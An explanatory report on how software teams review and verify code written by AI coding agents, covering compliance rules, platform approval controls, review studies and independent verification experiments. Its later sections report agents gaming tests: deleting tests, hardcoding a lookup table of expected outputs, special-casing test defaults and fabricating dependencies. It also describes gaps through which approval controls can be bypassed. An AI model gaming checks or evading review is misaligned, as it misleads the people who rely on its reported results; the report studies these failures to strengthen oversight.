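Suppose the shop turns this on and requires one approval. An engineer's agent uploads the rate limiter from the engineer's account, Copilot approves it, and the change can merge without any person having read it. This satisfies the repository's rule but not Level 4, because the engineer is the only trusted person involved. GitHub's *Application card* recommends supplementing Copilot's reviews with careful human review because Copilot can miss problems, especially in large or complex changes. More cautiously, the shop could use the path limits to let Copilot approve only certain changes, such as those to the help pages, though the help.md example shows how such a boundary can fail.

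It is less clear whether Copilot's reviewer may give the required approval for a change Copilot wrote. Microsoft's training page requires human approval for the cloud agent's pull requests, which would rule this out. GitHub's announcement does not address this case.

Cursor, a code editor with its own agents, has a similar product. It estimates the risk of each pull request and can approve those below a threshold the customer sets. According to Farrag and Saber, it withholds approval when Cursor's AI reviewers report findings that need a person's attention. It also handles changes to the approval policy better than Copilot's reviewer does. If a pull request alters the policy, Cursor applies the version already on the main branch or requires human review, so a change can't loosen the rules for its own approval.

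Cursor's automations, however, run under the login of the person who configured them until the team moves them to a shared account. An automation's approval could therefore appear to come from that person, much as it could when agents use two people's accounts. The documentation that Farrag and Saber collected doesn't make clear which name appears on the approval.

In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a second model blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved and from approving its own work. The user can override the block manually, so this check keeps one person involved but does not require two. Cognition's agent Devin only recommends human review before a merge.

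Platforms can also fail to enforce the final-revision condition. GitHub's automatic merging completes a merge as soon as the required reviews and tests are in place. A push from someone without write access turns it off, but Farrag and Saber point out that a push from an agent with write access does not. A colleague could approve the rate limiter, the agent could then push another fix, and GitHub could merge a version that nobody approved. Two settings prevent this. One cancels old approvals when new code arrives, and the other requires approval from someone who didn't make the latest push. GitHub's documentation does not give a default for either setting, but Farrag and Saber infer that both are initially off.

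Administrators can also make exceptions to most of these controls. Where a rule about permitted commit authors blocks Copilot, GitHub suggests adding the agent to the list of accounts that may bypass the rule. An agent can acquire a robot exception this way without anyone deciding whether it should have one.

### Author and reviewer in PCI DSS and SOC 2

Many companies first meet a two-person rule in a payment card or SOC 2 audit, and both differ from SLSA in what they separate. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to businesses that handle card data, which would include the online shop if its own software processes card payments. Requirement 6.2.3.1 of version 4.0.1, as reproduced on the unofficial site WithPCI, applies when a company reviews code manually. The reviewers must be "individuals other than the originating code author" who know about code-review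 techniques and secure coding. Management must also review and approve the change before release.

SLSA requires two people to agree to a change, while PCI DSS requires the reviewer to be someone other than the "originating code author." Under PCI DSS, the person who requested the rate limiter may review it if the agent counts as its author, but a colleague must review it if the requester counts as the author because the agent worked at their direction. The purpose of the separation favors treating the requester as the author, since someone who asked for a backdoor would also approve it. A company could still defend treating the agent as the author on the literal wording, because the agent composed the code.

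Management approval adds a second person in either case. If the requester reviews the agent's code and a manager approves the release, that might satisfy PCI DSS. It could also satisfy SLSA if both are trusted persons who agreed to the final revision on the platform. The manager would then be the only check on the requester, and a manager who approves a list of forty changes at the end of the week is a much weaker check than a colleague who reads a single change.

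A company can also avoid the question by using automated reviews. The broader requirement, 6.2.3, allows manual reviews, automated reviews or a combination, as WithPCI reproduces it, and 6.2.3.1 requires a reviewer other than the author only for manual ones. If an AI reviewer counts as an automated process, which is the natural reading, the company could have a second agent check every change without a separate human reviewer. The assessor would still interview staff and examine evidence that the reviews took place. Automated review was already an option when it mostly meant static analysis, but AI reviewers that comment on design and approve changes make it a plausible replacement for the human reviewer, and the wording doesn't prohibit this.

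SOC 2 gives companies even more discretion. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a service provider's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The main criterion for software changes, CC8.1, calls for a company to authorize, test and approve changes before implementing them, but it does not require the approver to be someone other than the author. Guidance elsewhere in the criteria addresses separation of duties, but lets management use alternative controls where separation isn't practical.

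A SOC 2 auditor tests the controls that a company has described. If the company has said that a second engineer approves every change, an approval from Copilot doesn't satisfy the control. If it has said only that an authorized reviewer approves every change, it could authorize Copilot and pass the test. Two companies can therefore both have clean SOC 2 reports even if only one requires a second person, so a customer needs to read the description of the control as well as the auditor's opinion.

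Neither the AICPA nor the council that maintains PCI DSS appears to have published an interpretation in 2026 of who counts as the author of agent-written code. Until one does, companies and their assessors have to decide case by case. A company could avoid most disputes with its own rule that the person who requests a change never counts as its independent reviewer, whichever account the agent uses.

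### The dispute over requiring a second person

Requiring two people to agree to a change was contentious before agents entered the discussion. In a blog post on the draft Source track, three SLSA contributors call two-party review "a controversial topic" in their community, which had postponed the requirement because it could not agree on whether to include it. The contributors brought it back after work on SLSA's list of threats persuaded them that it was the strongest available control against many kinds of malicious source code changes.

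The objection was that a small project with one maintainer has nobody to give the second approval, although large companies tend to adopt two-person review early. The contributors responded by placing two-person review at the highest level, so that a solo maintainer could still reach Levels 1 to 3. They also suggested that reviewers focus on security-relevant properties, partly to dispel the impression that a review has to include arguing over variable names.

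Coding agents strengthen the objection in one respect, because a solo maintainer can now produce far more code while the number of people available to approve it has not grown. An AI reviewer is an obvious substitute and may find mistakes the maintainer would miss, but it could also share blind spots with the agent that wrote the code.

However, an AI reviewer can't do the second person's specific job, which is to stop a maintainer who turns malicious or a thief who takes over the maintainer's account. The maintainer chooses the reviewer, writes its instructions and can switch it off, so whoever controls the account also controls the reviewer. At least for this purpose, SLSA's requirement for human reviewers still makes sense now that agents can review code.

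Solo projects can still tell their users about the checks they have. SLSA lets organizations add their own labels to the summary that a platform issues with each version of the code, provided the labels begin with "ORG_SOURCE_". A maintainer could use one to report that an AI reviewer examined every change, without claiming that two people agreed to it.

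## What a reviewer's approval shows when agents write the code

Two-person rules count approvals, so their effectiveness depends on how well each approver reviewed the code. In the ordering example, a colleague could approve the rate limiter after studying it for an hour or for ten seconds, and the platform would record the same event.

Even when people wrote all the code, reviewers sometimes approved changes without understanding them as well as customers assumed. Agents make this worse because they produce changes faster than people can read them, and because the person who submits a change may be unable to explain it.

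### What the SSDF asks for

Task PW.7.1 accepts human review, tool analysis or both, so a company can follow it without anyone reading the code. That wording comes from the draft by Booth and colleagues, and NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page lists the earlier version 1.1 as final.

Under task PW.7.2, the organization logs and triages "all discovered issues and recommended remediations". A careful review that finds no issues therefore leaves nothing to log under this task, and the log would look the same if no review had taken place.

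Some of the optional examples go further, but none sets a standard for how much a reviewer should understand before approving a change. One has expert reviewers check the code for backdoors, another has the team "document all discussions and other feedback", and a third has a person go through a static analysis tool's findings. A fourth lets automated tools find and fix known unsafe practices as code arrives.

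### What reviewers could rely on before agents

Although PW.7 doesn't mention it, reviewers have relied on human authors being able to explain their changes and writing slowly enough for colleagues to keep up.

A reviewer can ask a human author why the rate limiter keeps separate counts, and the author either knows the reason or admits to not having thought about it. If an agent wrote the code, the requester may have to pass the question to the agent, which can generate a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the original choice. The reviewer might not notice that the agent is answering. Farrag and Saber report that Claude Code can post replies to review comments from the requester's own account, with only a label in the text to show that an agent wrote them.

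Writing a line of code by hand generally takes longer than reading it, so a team whose members all write and review can keep the two activities roughly in balance without planning for it.

Even with these advantages, review caught fewer bugs than its reputation suggests. Farrag and Saber summarize the main studies. Bacchelli and Bird (2013) sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft and found that 14% concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements to the code. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka and colleagues, 2015) reported that about 15% of comments indicated possible defects and at least 50% concerned maintainability. Reviews were also quick at Google, where Sadowski and colleagues (2018) found that developers committed 70% of changes within 24 hours of sending them out for review, and that over 80% of changes needed at most one round of comments.

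These figures come from single companies and count comments, so they don't measure what share of all bugs the reviewers caught. One comment about a backdoor can also matter more than a hundred about variable names. In three open-source projects, McIntosh and colleagues (2014) found more defects after release in components where reviewers had participated little, for example by approving changes without discussion. Those components may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that discussion is a useful sign of a real review.

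*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge transfer, onboarding, team awareness and governance as purposes of review besides finding bugs. An approval was never strong evidence that code had no bugs, but if the reviewer had read the change, it was better evidence that a second person knew about it and could help if it broke.

### The duty to check and the missing record

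Many coding-agent providers make their customers responsible for checking the output. Farrag and Saber examined whether anything in the workflow records that a customer has done so. The 121 documents they archived in August 2026 cover four tools (GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code) and the platform controls that apply to the tools' work, and include 18 policy documents from seven providers. They divided the workflow into nine events, from assigning a task to deploying the result. For each event they noted who may act, whose identity the platform records, who must check the work, whether anything forces the check, and what record remains. They noted who bears the consequences once for each provider, because the terms don't address individual events.

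The documents describe many records of events such as commits, reviews and merges, but Farrag and Saber found none, for any event or tool, that shows the customer carried out the required check. GitHub's audit log, for example, lists each submitted review but has no field for whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented, or for what the reviewer assessed. The entries expire after 180 days. GitHub's pull request pages do label approvals, so an auditor can often find out who approved a change, but the label doesn't show what the approver looked at either.

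A control that requires a person to act can leave equally little evidence of review. By default, GitHub does not run automated workflows on Copilot's pull requests until a user with write access clicks a button. The click does not show whether the user read the code.

Cursor's terms make users responsible for evaluating the code it suggests, yet its approval product can do that evaluation for low-risk pull requests and record the result as an approval. Farrag and Saber object that the documented approval looks the same whether a person or the product made the judgment, so nobody can tell from it whether the user evaluated the code. They don't call this a legal contradiction, since a customer can delegate a check and remain responsible for it.

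GitHub's terms require individual users to review, test and validate AI output before using it. But Farrag and Saber found no such requirement in the three documents they checked for volume-license customers, who are the most likely to run agents at scale. General law may still impose such a duty.

The study also classified 18 checking mechanisms. Fifteen block work until the check is done, but customers can turn off, leave off or bypass 13 of those. For nine of the 15, no vendor clearly states the default, so Farrag and Saber had to infer it.

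To test the classification, a second person repeated 25 of the decisions without seeing the original answers and agreed on 23. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two coders agree completely, was 0.81 for whether a mechanism forces a check and 0.75 for who performs it. Both figures are rough because they are based on only 13 and 12 decisions. More seriously, later readers overturned five of the study's eight claims that a vendor's documentation didn't cover something. The finding that the record is missing is also a claim that something is absent. Rereading the vendors' pages supported it, but a vendor may store more than it documents.

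Farrag and Saber acknowledge the more basic objection that reading leaves no natural trace, so a compulsory record would show only that someone had complied with the rule. Reviewers would soon click a box marked "I have read this change" out of habit. The objection suggests that evidence of understanding has to come from somewhere other than the approval form, but it doesn't make existing approvals any more informative.

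### How people review agent-written changes

Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in public repositories in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, close to the rate for code written by people.

In 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues consider both choices defensible. The payment card standard has the same ambiguity about who the "originating code author" is.

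A review can also leave little sign of what the reviewer did. According to Farrag and Saber, Peralta and colleagues manually inspected 717 agent-written pull requests from a set of 9,799 that people had reviewed. Only 15.4% of the merged ones showed explicit reviewer involvement, and 33.1% of the rejected ones had no visible reason for the rejection.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, measured how much reviewers wrote in open-source AI projects from 224 organizations, comparing early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. The data covered 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. For pull requests with no detected AI use, the share reviewed by someone other than the author stayed at about 80%. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower where AI use was detectable, though this gap disappeared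 after weighting by contributor. The share was below 30% for accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, which Bodkin and colleagues treat as automated fleets.

Comments per thousand lines fell much further. By June 2026 they were 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests with detected AI use and 46% for the rest. Some of the rest probably contained AI-written code too, since many developers don't label it. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.8 times as much code, the rate would have fallen by roughly the same amount. Reviewers may therefore be working as hard as before on far more code.

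### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence from inside a company comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The paper analyzes 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at an unnamed business software company between January 2024 and April 2026, together with logs of who had used AI tools. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

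The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled. The company made up most of the difference with automated reviews.

| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
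| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Almost all of the drop in human review was in reviews with written comments. Among the changes people reviewed, the share approved without comment rose from a little over half to roughly 70%. Such an approval gives an auditor the least evidence about the review, though it can follow a careful reading that found no problems. McIntosh and colleagues also associated this kind of approval with more defects.

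The company's quality measures did not get worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the measures miss many defects and incidents. The rate limiter's flaw would not affect these measures until somebody noticed it.

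Reviewers gave AI-written changes at least as much attention as others. After the goal took effect, they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge, allowing for author, month and size. As in the open-source projects, the volume of work seems to explain the thinner reviews better than its authorship does. Labeling agent-written changes for extra scrutiny would therefore do little by itself, especially since about 90% of the company's pull requests carried the AI label by the end.

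He and colleagues consider the company an unusually favorable setting, with no limits on AI spending and many new repositories. Its output gains and the pressure on its reviewers may both be greater than elsewhere.

### How much of the Bun port one person could read

Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, shows how much faster agents can write code than people can read it. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) reports that the job took 11 days and cost $165,000 in model use. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) discloses that Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025 and that much of the work used an unreleased version of Claude.

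The original program had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, according to Sumner's figures in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. The AI-written news site Machine Herald (2026), citing GitHub's data, reports that the rewrite's pull request added 1,009,257 lines across 2,188 files.

A reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour for eight hours a day would cover 35,200 lines in 11 days.

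| Lines to read | Share one reviewer covers in 88 hours | Reviewers needed to cover everything in 88 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 535,496 (original program) | 6.6% | 16 |
| 1,009,257 (added by the pull request) | 3.5% | 29 |

The reading speed is an assumption, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. A single reviewer would have to read about 11,500 lines an hour, or more than three lines a second, to cover every added line in the time available. Comparing each Rust file with its Zig original would take even longer.

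A team willing to wait could still have read the whole change. At 400 lines an hour, that would have taken about 2,500 hours. Sumner estimated that rewriting Bun by hand would occupy a small team for a year, which for three engineers is about 6,000 hours. Thorough human review would have taken less than half the labor of writing the code by hand, but it would have extended an 11-day project to months unless the company brought in dozens of reviewers.

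The team relied mainly on other checks, which Willison (2026) says included trial runs and adversarial review. Adversarial review generally means having one model look for faults in another's work. This approach suits a translation better than most projects because the old program shows how the new one should behave, whereas the rate limiter had no earlier version to compare with.

The results so far are mixed. Sumner reports that Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since June 17 and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison confirmed in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now* that his own copy contained it. But the software developer Piirainen points out in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that by mid-August Bun had gone three months without a stable release, its longest gap since 2022. Lockwood counted 1,277 open pull requests from the project's bot on July 9 and 2,475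 on July 27, a net increase of about 67 a day. The backlog shows that agents proposed changes faster than the project could deal with them, but also that the project wasn't merging everything its agents wrote.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) says code quality was his team's main problem with the human-written version of Bun, before the port. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, so his assessment is hardly neutral, but it is a reminder that a human author doesn't guarantee careful code.

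### Teams that merge without human reading

The clearest evidence that code is merged without human review comes from the company that He and colleagues studied. By April 2026, about a third of its pull requests had no human review, and late in the study it began sending some through AI review and automatic approval. Because its merge rate stayed high, many of the changes without human review must have gone into the product.

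For other teams, the evidence is mostly indirect. Piirainen quotes Sumner saying that most of Bun's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude", though this describes who starts the work rather than who reads it. Bodkin and colleagues cite an AI adoption scale by Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who places Anthropic at the third step and moving toward the fourth. At the third step, the safeguards are automated reviews and limits on what agents can take in, and people intervene only for exceptions. At the fourth, hundreds or thousands of agents run, most of them started by other agents.

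They also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". These are individual accounts, so they don't establish how many changes either company merges unread. Google says its engineers approve AI-generated code, but approval doesn't show that they read it.

### Moving human attention to plans and risky changes

If people can't read everything, they have to choose what to read. A moderate position is that they should focus on specifications, plans and the riskiest changes. Some of the practitioners whose writing Agarwal and colleagues collected go further and argue that AI reviewers, or the agent's own checks, can replace human review altogether.

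Plans are short, and some mistakes are easier to see in them than in code. If the agent's plan for the ordering service had included "each server counts its own requests", anyone who knew the shop runs four servers could have caught the flaw in seconds. In the finished change, the same decision might be one setting in a library call, somewhere in four edited files. Catching it in the plan also saves the agent from building the wrong thing.

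Coding tools differ in whether the agent must wait for the user to approve its plan. According to Farrag and Saber, Cursor and Claude Code have a plan mode in which the agent can't edit files until the user approves its plan, but the user has to choose that mode. Copilot's cloud agent produces a plan that the user can inspect, but it doesn't have to wait for approval.

Ranking changes by risk applies the same reasoning to code. The online shop could require careful reading of any change that affects payments, logins or customer data, and let automated checks handle corrections to the help pages. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review, set targets for the depth and coverage of review, and track the code that people no longer read.

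The SSDF allows all of this. Booth and colleagues' examples include more rigorous assessment of high-risk areas and records of design decisions for later audits. A company that moved its reviewers from routine code to plans could arguably follow the framework more closely than one whose engineers approve everything without comment.

But the code can depart from the plan, or the plan can leave out the decision that matters. A plan to "limit each customer to 100 requests a minute" sounds correct but doesn't specify where the count is kept. An agent misled by hostile text probably wouldn't list a backdoor among its planned steps. Someone or something still has to examine the code for risks like these, and how well AI reviewers do that is a separate question.

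Errors in risk ranking can also go unnoticed, because nobody reads a change that the ranking wrongly marks as safe. A team could guard against this by having people read a random sample of the changes ranked low-risk and compare what they find with the ranking.

People who stop reading code may gradually become worse at judging plans. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library understood it less well. Experienced engineers may keep their skills longer, but a reviewer still has to know that the shop runs four servers, and that a library might keep a separate count on each, to spot the flaw in the plan.

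Agarwal and colleagues conclude from the articles and Reddit threads they collected that AI's effect on the quality of review depends on the expertise of a team's members and on how the team organizes its reviews. They present this as a theory for others to test, since it rests on what practitioners say about review and not on measured results.

The moderate position is persuasive where a team already approves most changes without comment, because the team would lose little real scrutiny. It is weakest for changes where a single hidden line could do serious damage. A supplier that adopts it should tell customers which changes people read, since "we review every change" would otherwise mislead them.

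### Testing whether anyone understands the code

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly with "comprehension audits". An independent auditor picks a piece of work, studies it and calls in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. No single person has to know everything, but together they must be able to explain every important aspect.

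The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the organization pauses any release that depends on the work until its people can show they understand it. Repeated failures lead to wider restrictions on the team. The proposal prohibits punishing individuals, partly so that they have less reason to bluff.

For the rate limiter, an auditor would only have to ask the requester and the reviewer where the service keeps its count. If neither knew, the audit would reveal this gap in their knowledge, which the approval had hidden, even if the auditor didn't know the design was wrong.

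The audits sample the work, so an organization doesn't need to examine every change. If a fraction *f* of the pieces of work would fail and the auditor picks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. When a quarter would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. When only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. The method is therefore good at detecting a team that has generally lost track of its code, but poor at finding a single badly understood change.

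Nobody has yet tried the full audit procedure. Engineers could study the code between the notice and the meeting, and auditors who depend on a company's money or cooperation may hesitate to fail it. To address these problems, Bodkin and colleagues propose short notice, independent oversight and questions about what people understood when they approved the work. They designed the audits for leading AI developers, where they consider the risk high enough to justify the expense, and leave their use on ordinary software to future research.

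A lighter version might suit the online shop. Once a month, an engineer from another team could choose two merged changes at random and ask the people who requested and approved them to explain the design. The shop would have to accept some embarrassing answers, and that a colleague is less independent than an outside auditor.

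## Independent testing when agents write both the code and the checks

A team can test code that nobody has time to read. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. This works the same way whoever wrote the program, but somebody has to choose the input and expected result. In the ordering example, the agent chose both, and its tests passed because they ran on a single server.

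### Why standards separate the maker from the checker

Development teams can't be completely objective about their own work, according to NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*, a guide to overseeing independent verification and validation (IV&V) of the agency's software. Even a team's own testers see the product as partly theirs and are uncomfortable considering that it might be wrong. Outsiders also understand the problem differently, so they notice subtle errors that the developers overlook. Independence therefore means that the checker is unlikely to share the maker's motives or errors.

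Although a coding agent has no pride in its work, it usually stops when the tests pass, and it can make them pass by weakening a test instead of fixing the code. A second session of the same model doesn't have the first session's conversation, but it may still overlook the same things.

The SSDF requires little independence. Task PW.2.1 allows people or automated processes to review a design, but only the people must not have worked on it. That was reasonable when an automated check was a program with fixed rules, which could hardly have helped design the software. But the wording doesn't rule out an agent designing the rate limiter and then reviewing its own design as an automated process, which agents can now do.

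Example 9 under PW.5.1 comes closer to a rule about self-checking. Booth and colleagues suggest there that developers review their own code "to complement (not replace)" review by other people or tools. If the agent is the developer, its self-review can't replace review by other people or tools. The example doesn't specify whether a new session of the same model counts as another tool or as the same developer.

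Practice PW.8 covers testing executable code. In PW.8.1, an organization decides whether and how to test, and in PW.8.2 it designs and runs the tests and records the results. Neither task specifies who should design the tests. The optional examples are more helpful about what to test. One has testers consider the infrastructure the software will use in production, and another, new in the 1.2 draft, calls for robust tests of features that depend on outside libraries. Either could have led a tester to run the rate limiter on four servers.

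### Stricter rules for spacecraft and aircraft

Standards for critical software go much further. The current version of IEEE 1012, a general standard for verification and validation, sets different requirements for different integrity levels (IEEE, 2025). NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) takes its definitions from that standard. Verification provides evidence that software conforms to its requirements, and validation provides evidence that it solves the right problem. For the rate limiter, verification means checking that it stops a customer at the stated number, and validation means finding out whether that keeps the ordering service fast.

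NASA's own assurance standard divides independence into three parts:

- **Technical independence** means that the checkers took no part in developing the system.
- **Managerial independence** means that they belong to a different organization and decide for themselves what to test and how.
- **Financial independence** means that the developers don't control their budget.

A National Academies review of Space Shuttle software calls independence the most misunderstood feature of IV&V and warns that deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to cut the checking when they need it most.

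*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adapts the three parts of independence to agents. For technical independence, the checking agent (the verifier) must not see the conversation, reasoning or tests of the agent that wrote the code (the builder). For managerial independence, the builder must not be able to start, configure or stop the verifier. Instead of a separate budget, the verifier needs a goal that doesn't depend on the builder's success. Many current setups would fail the managerial condition because the coding agent launches its own reviewer as a subtask and writes the reviewer's instructions.

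The aviation standard DO-178C classifies software by the harm a failure could cause, with Level A the strictest. An FAA report that reconstructs the standard's reasoning lists ten objectives, not counting those on test coverage, that need independent evidence at Level B. One is that the source code complies with its detailed requirements.

The aviation documents describe independence in terms of people. *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024), an informational paper from a EUROCAE and RTCA user group on DO-178C's companion for software tools, explains that whoever writes certain test cases for a tool should not be "the same person(s) who developed the tool". If agents wrote both the tool and the test cases, this wording gives an assessor little to apply, because no person wrote either.

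An online shop could never have justified the cost of a separate testing organization for a rate limiter. Agents make a separate verifier cheap, but it is less certain how independent that verifier is.

### Tests that repeat the agent's misreading

Suppose an agent is asked to "limit each customer to 100 requests a minute" and takes this to mean 100 on each server. It writes both the code and the tests to follow this reading. The tests all pass, and so would a thousand more from the same agent. Sion and April describe this as a case where a program and its tests match each other but not the specification.

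Letting the tester read the code first can make this worse. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites research by Huang and colleagues showing that when a model's prompt contains incorrect code, the tests it writes are substantially less accurate and find fewer bugs. One of the SSDF's examples under PW.8.2 recommends using source code to plan tests. This is good advice for testers who already know what the program should do, but a model may treat the code's current behavior as correct.

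### Code that fits the visible tests

An agent can also understand the task and still write code that does little more than pass the tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far passing tests can mislead about whether code meets its specification. Agents were given 30 programming tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task came with a written specification and a set of visible tests that the agent could run without limit. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, while a hidden set checked the same features in combination, without adding requirements to the specification.

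The agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests in most settings, whichever model they used. Scores on the hidden tests varied far more, and Claude Code's were roughly 43 to 48 percentage points below its visible scores. Large gaps were more common on large programs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size was a loose predictor (R² = 0.21).

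In the most extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler instead ran an existing one on the visible test programs, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and looked up the answers. This lookup program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run discarded the genuine compiler because it scored lower on the visible tests.

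Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, agents built features that worked alone but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping results couldn't find columns that came from a second table. Zhao and colleagues count any gap between visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking, a term for satisfying a measure without achieving its purpose. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which failing hidden tests is not by itself evidence of gaming. The stricter definition is fairer to the agent, but the customer receives a faulty database under either one.

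*ImpossibleBench* (2025) isolates deliberate cheating by making the tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by breaking the rules. Frontier models often cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more. Sion and April summarize the models' methods as ranging from deleting tests to changing what a comparison operator does. In SpecBench, by contrast, stronger models had smaller gaps. The two results are compatible if stronger models are better both at solving tasks and at finding shortcuts when no honest solution exists. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies, so the rates may have changed.

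Code fitted to the tests can be hard to spot in review. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent repairing a bug in Carbon, a library for handling dates. The agent noticed that a visible test used the default conversion factors, and it added a branch that checked for those defaults. A reviewer could easily take the branch for a legitimate special case.

In experiments from *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), agents that set up software sometimes made up replacements for missing components. Telling them not to do this reduced the behavior but didn't stop it.

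### When two checks miss the same defects

Adding a second check helps only if it catches defects that the first one misses. Suppose the first check misses a given defect with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*. If the misses are unrelated, both checks miss it with probability *pq*. If they have a correlation of *r*, the probability is:

*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

The added term is the covariance of the two misses, which equals *r* times the product of their standard deviations. When each check misses 20% of defects, each standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. A correlation of 0.5 therefore adds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08 to the 0.04 share of defects that both checks would miss if their misses were uncorrelated.

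| First check misses | Second check misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 4% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| 20% | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.5 | 8% |
| 20% | 30% | 0.2 | 9.7% |

With a correlation of 0.5, three times as many defects get past both checks as would if the checks were uncorrelated. The last two rows show that a strong reviewer that shares some of the builder's blind spots can let fewer defects through than a weaker one that shares hardly any.

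Forecasting research suggests how strongly AI models' errors can be correlated. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of the same model answered 50 yes-or-no questions, and their errors had an average correlation of about 0.68. By the usual formula, *n* forecasters whose errors have correlation *r* are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one copy alone.

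Using models from different suppliers may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data as one cause. Some of the answers may have been in that data, which could distort the correlations.

Forecasting differs from checking code, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, also shows that estimates of excess agreement between models can almost vanish if the analyst chooses a different baseline, such as one that allows for some questions being harder than others. A defect that both checks miss reaches the customer whatever the cause, but the cause affects which remedy to choose. A different model can help with blind spots that come from training, but not with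 a defect that is hard for any checker to see. People have the second problem too. Sion and April cite a classic experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that independently developed program versions still failed in correlated ways.

### An experiment with separate verifiers

Sion and April measured the effect of separation directly on code. Their builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote three small services and its own tests for them. One service handled documents and payments, one handled room bookings and one handled equipment loans. Other agents then wrote tests for the same services without seeing the builder's conversation. Sion and April compared the sets of tests on 46 faulty versions of the services. Each version had one small planted fault, and passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set. The researchers repeated the procedure five times and registered their two main hypotheses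 in advance.

| Who wrote the tests | What the tester saw | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | Specification, visible tests and code | 85.1% |
| A new session of the same model | Specification only | 90.6% |
| A new session of the same model | Specification and code | 93.7% |
| A new session of the same model | Specification first, then code | 95.4% |
| Another provider's model, GPT-5.5 | Specification first, then code | 85.1% |

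The same-model verifier that received the specification and then the code detected 11 faults more often than the builder's tests did, one less often, and 34 equally often. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006 after correction).

The builder's code was correct in every run, but its tests had gaps. The payment service, for example, used a key to recognize a repeated request and avoid charging twice. The builder correctly tied each key to a user but never tested this. When a planted fault tied the key to a login session instead, the builder's tests passed every time. A later change could therefore break the behavior without anyone noticing. Sion and April saw no code fitted to the tests rather than the specification, and no shared misreading of the specification, probably because the services were small and the specifications precise. SpecBench's larger programs provide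 better evidence of those failures.

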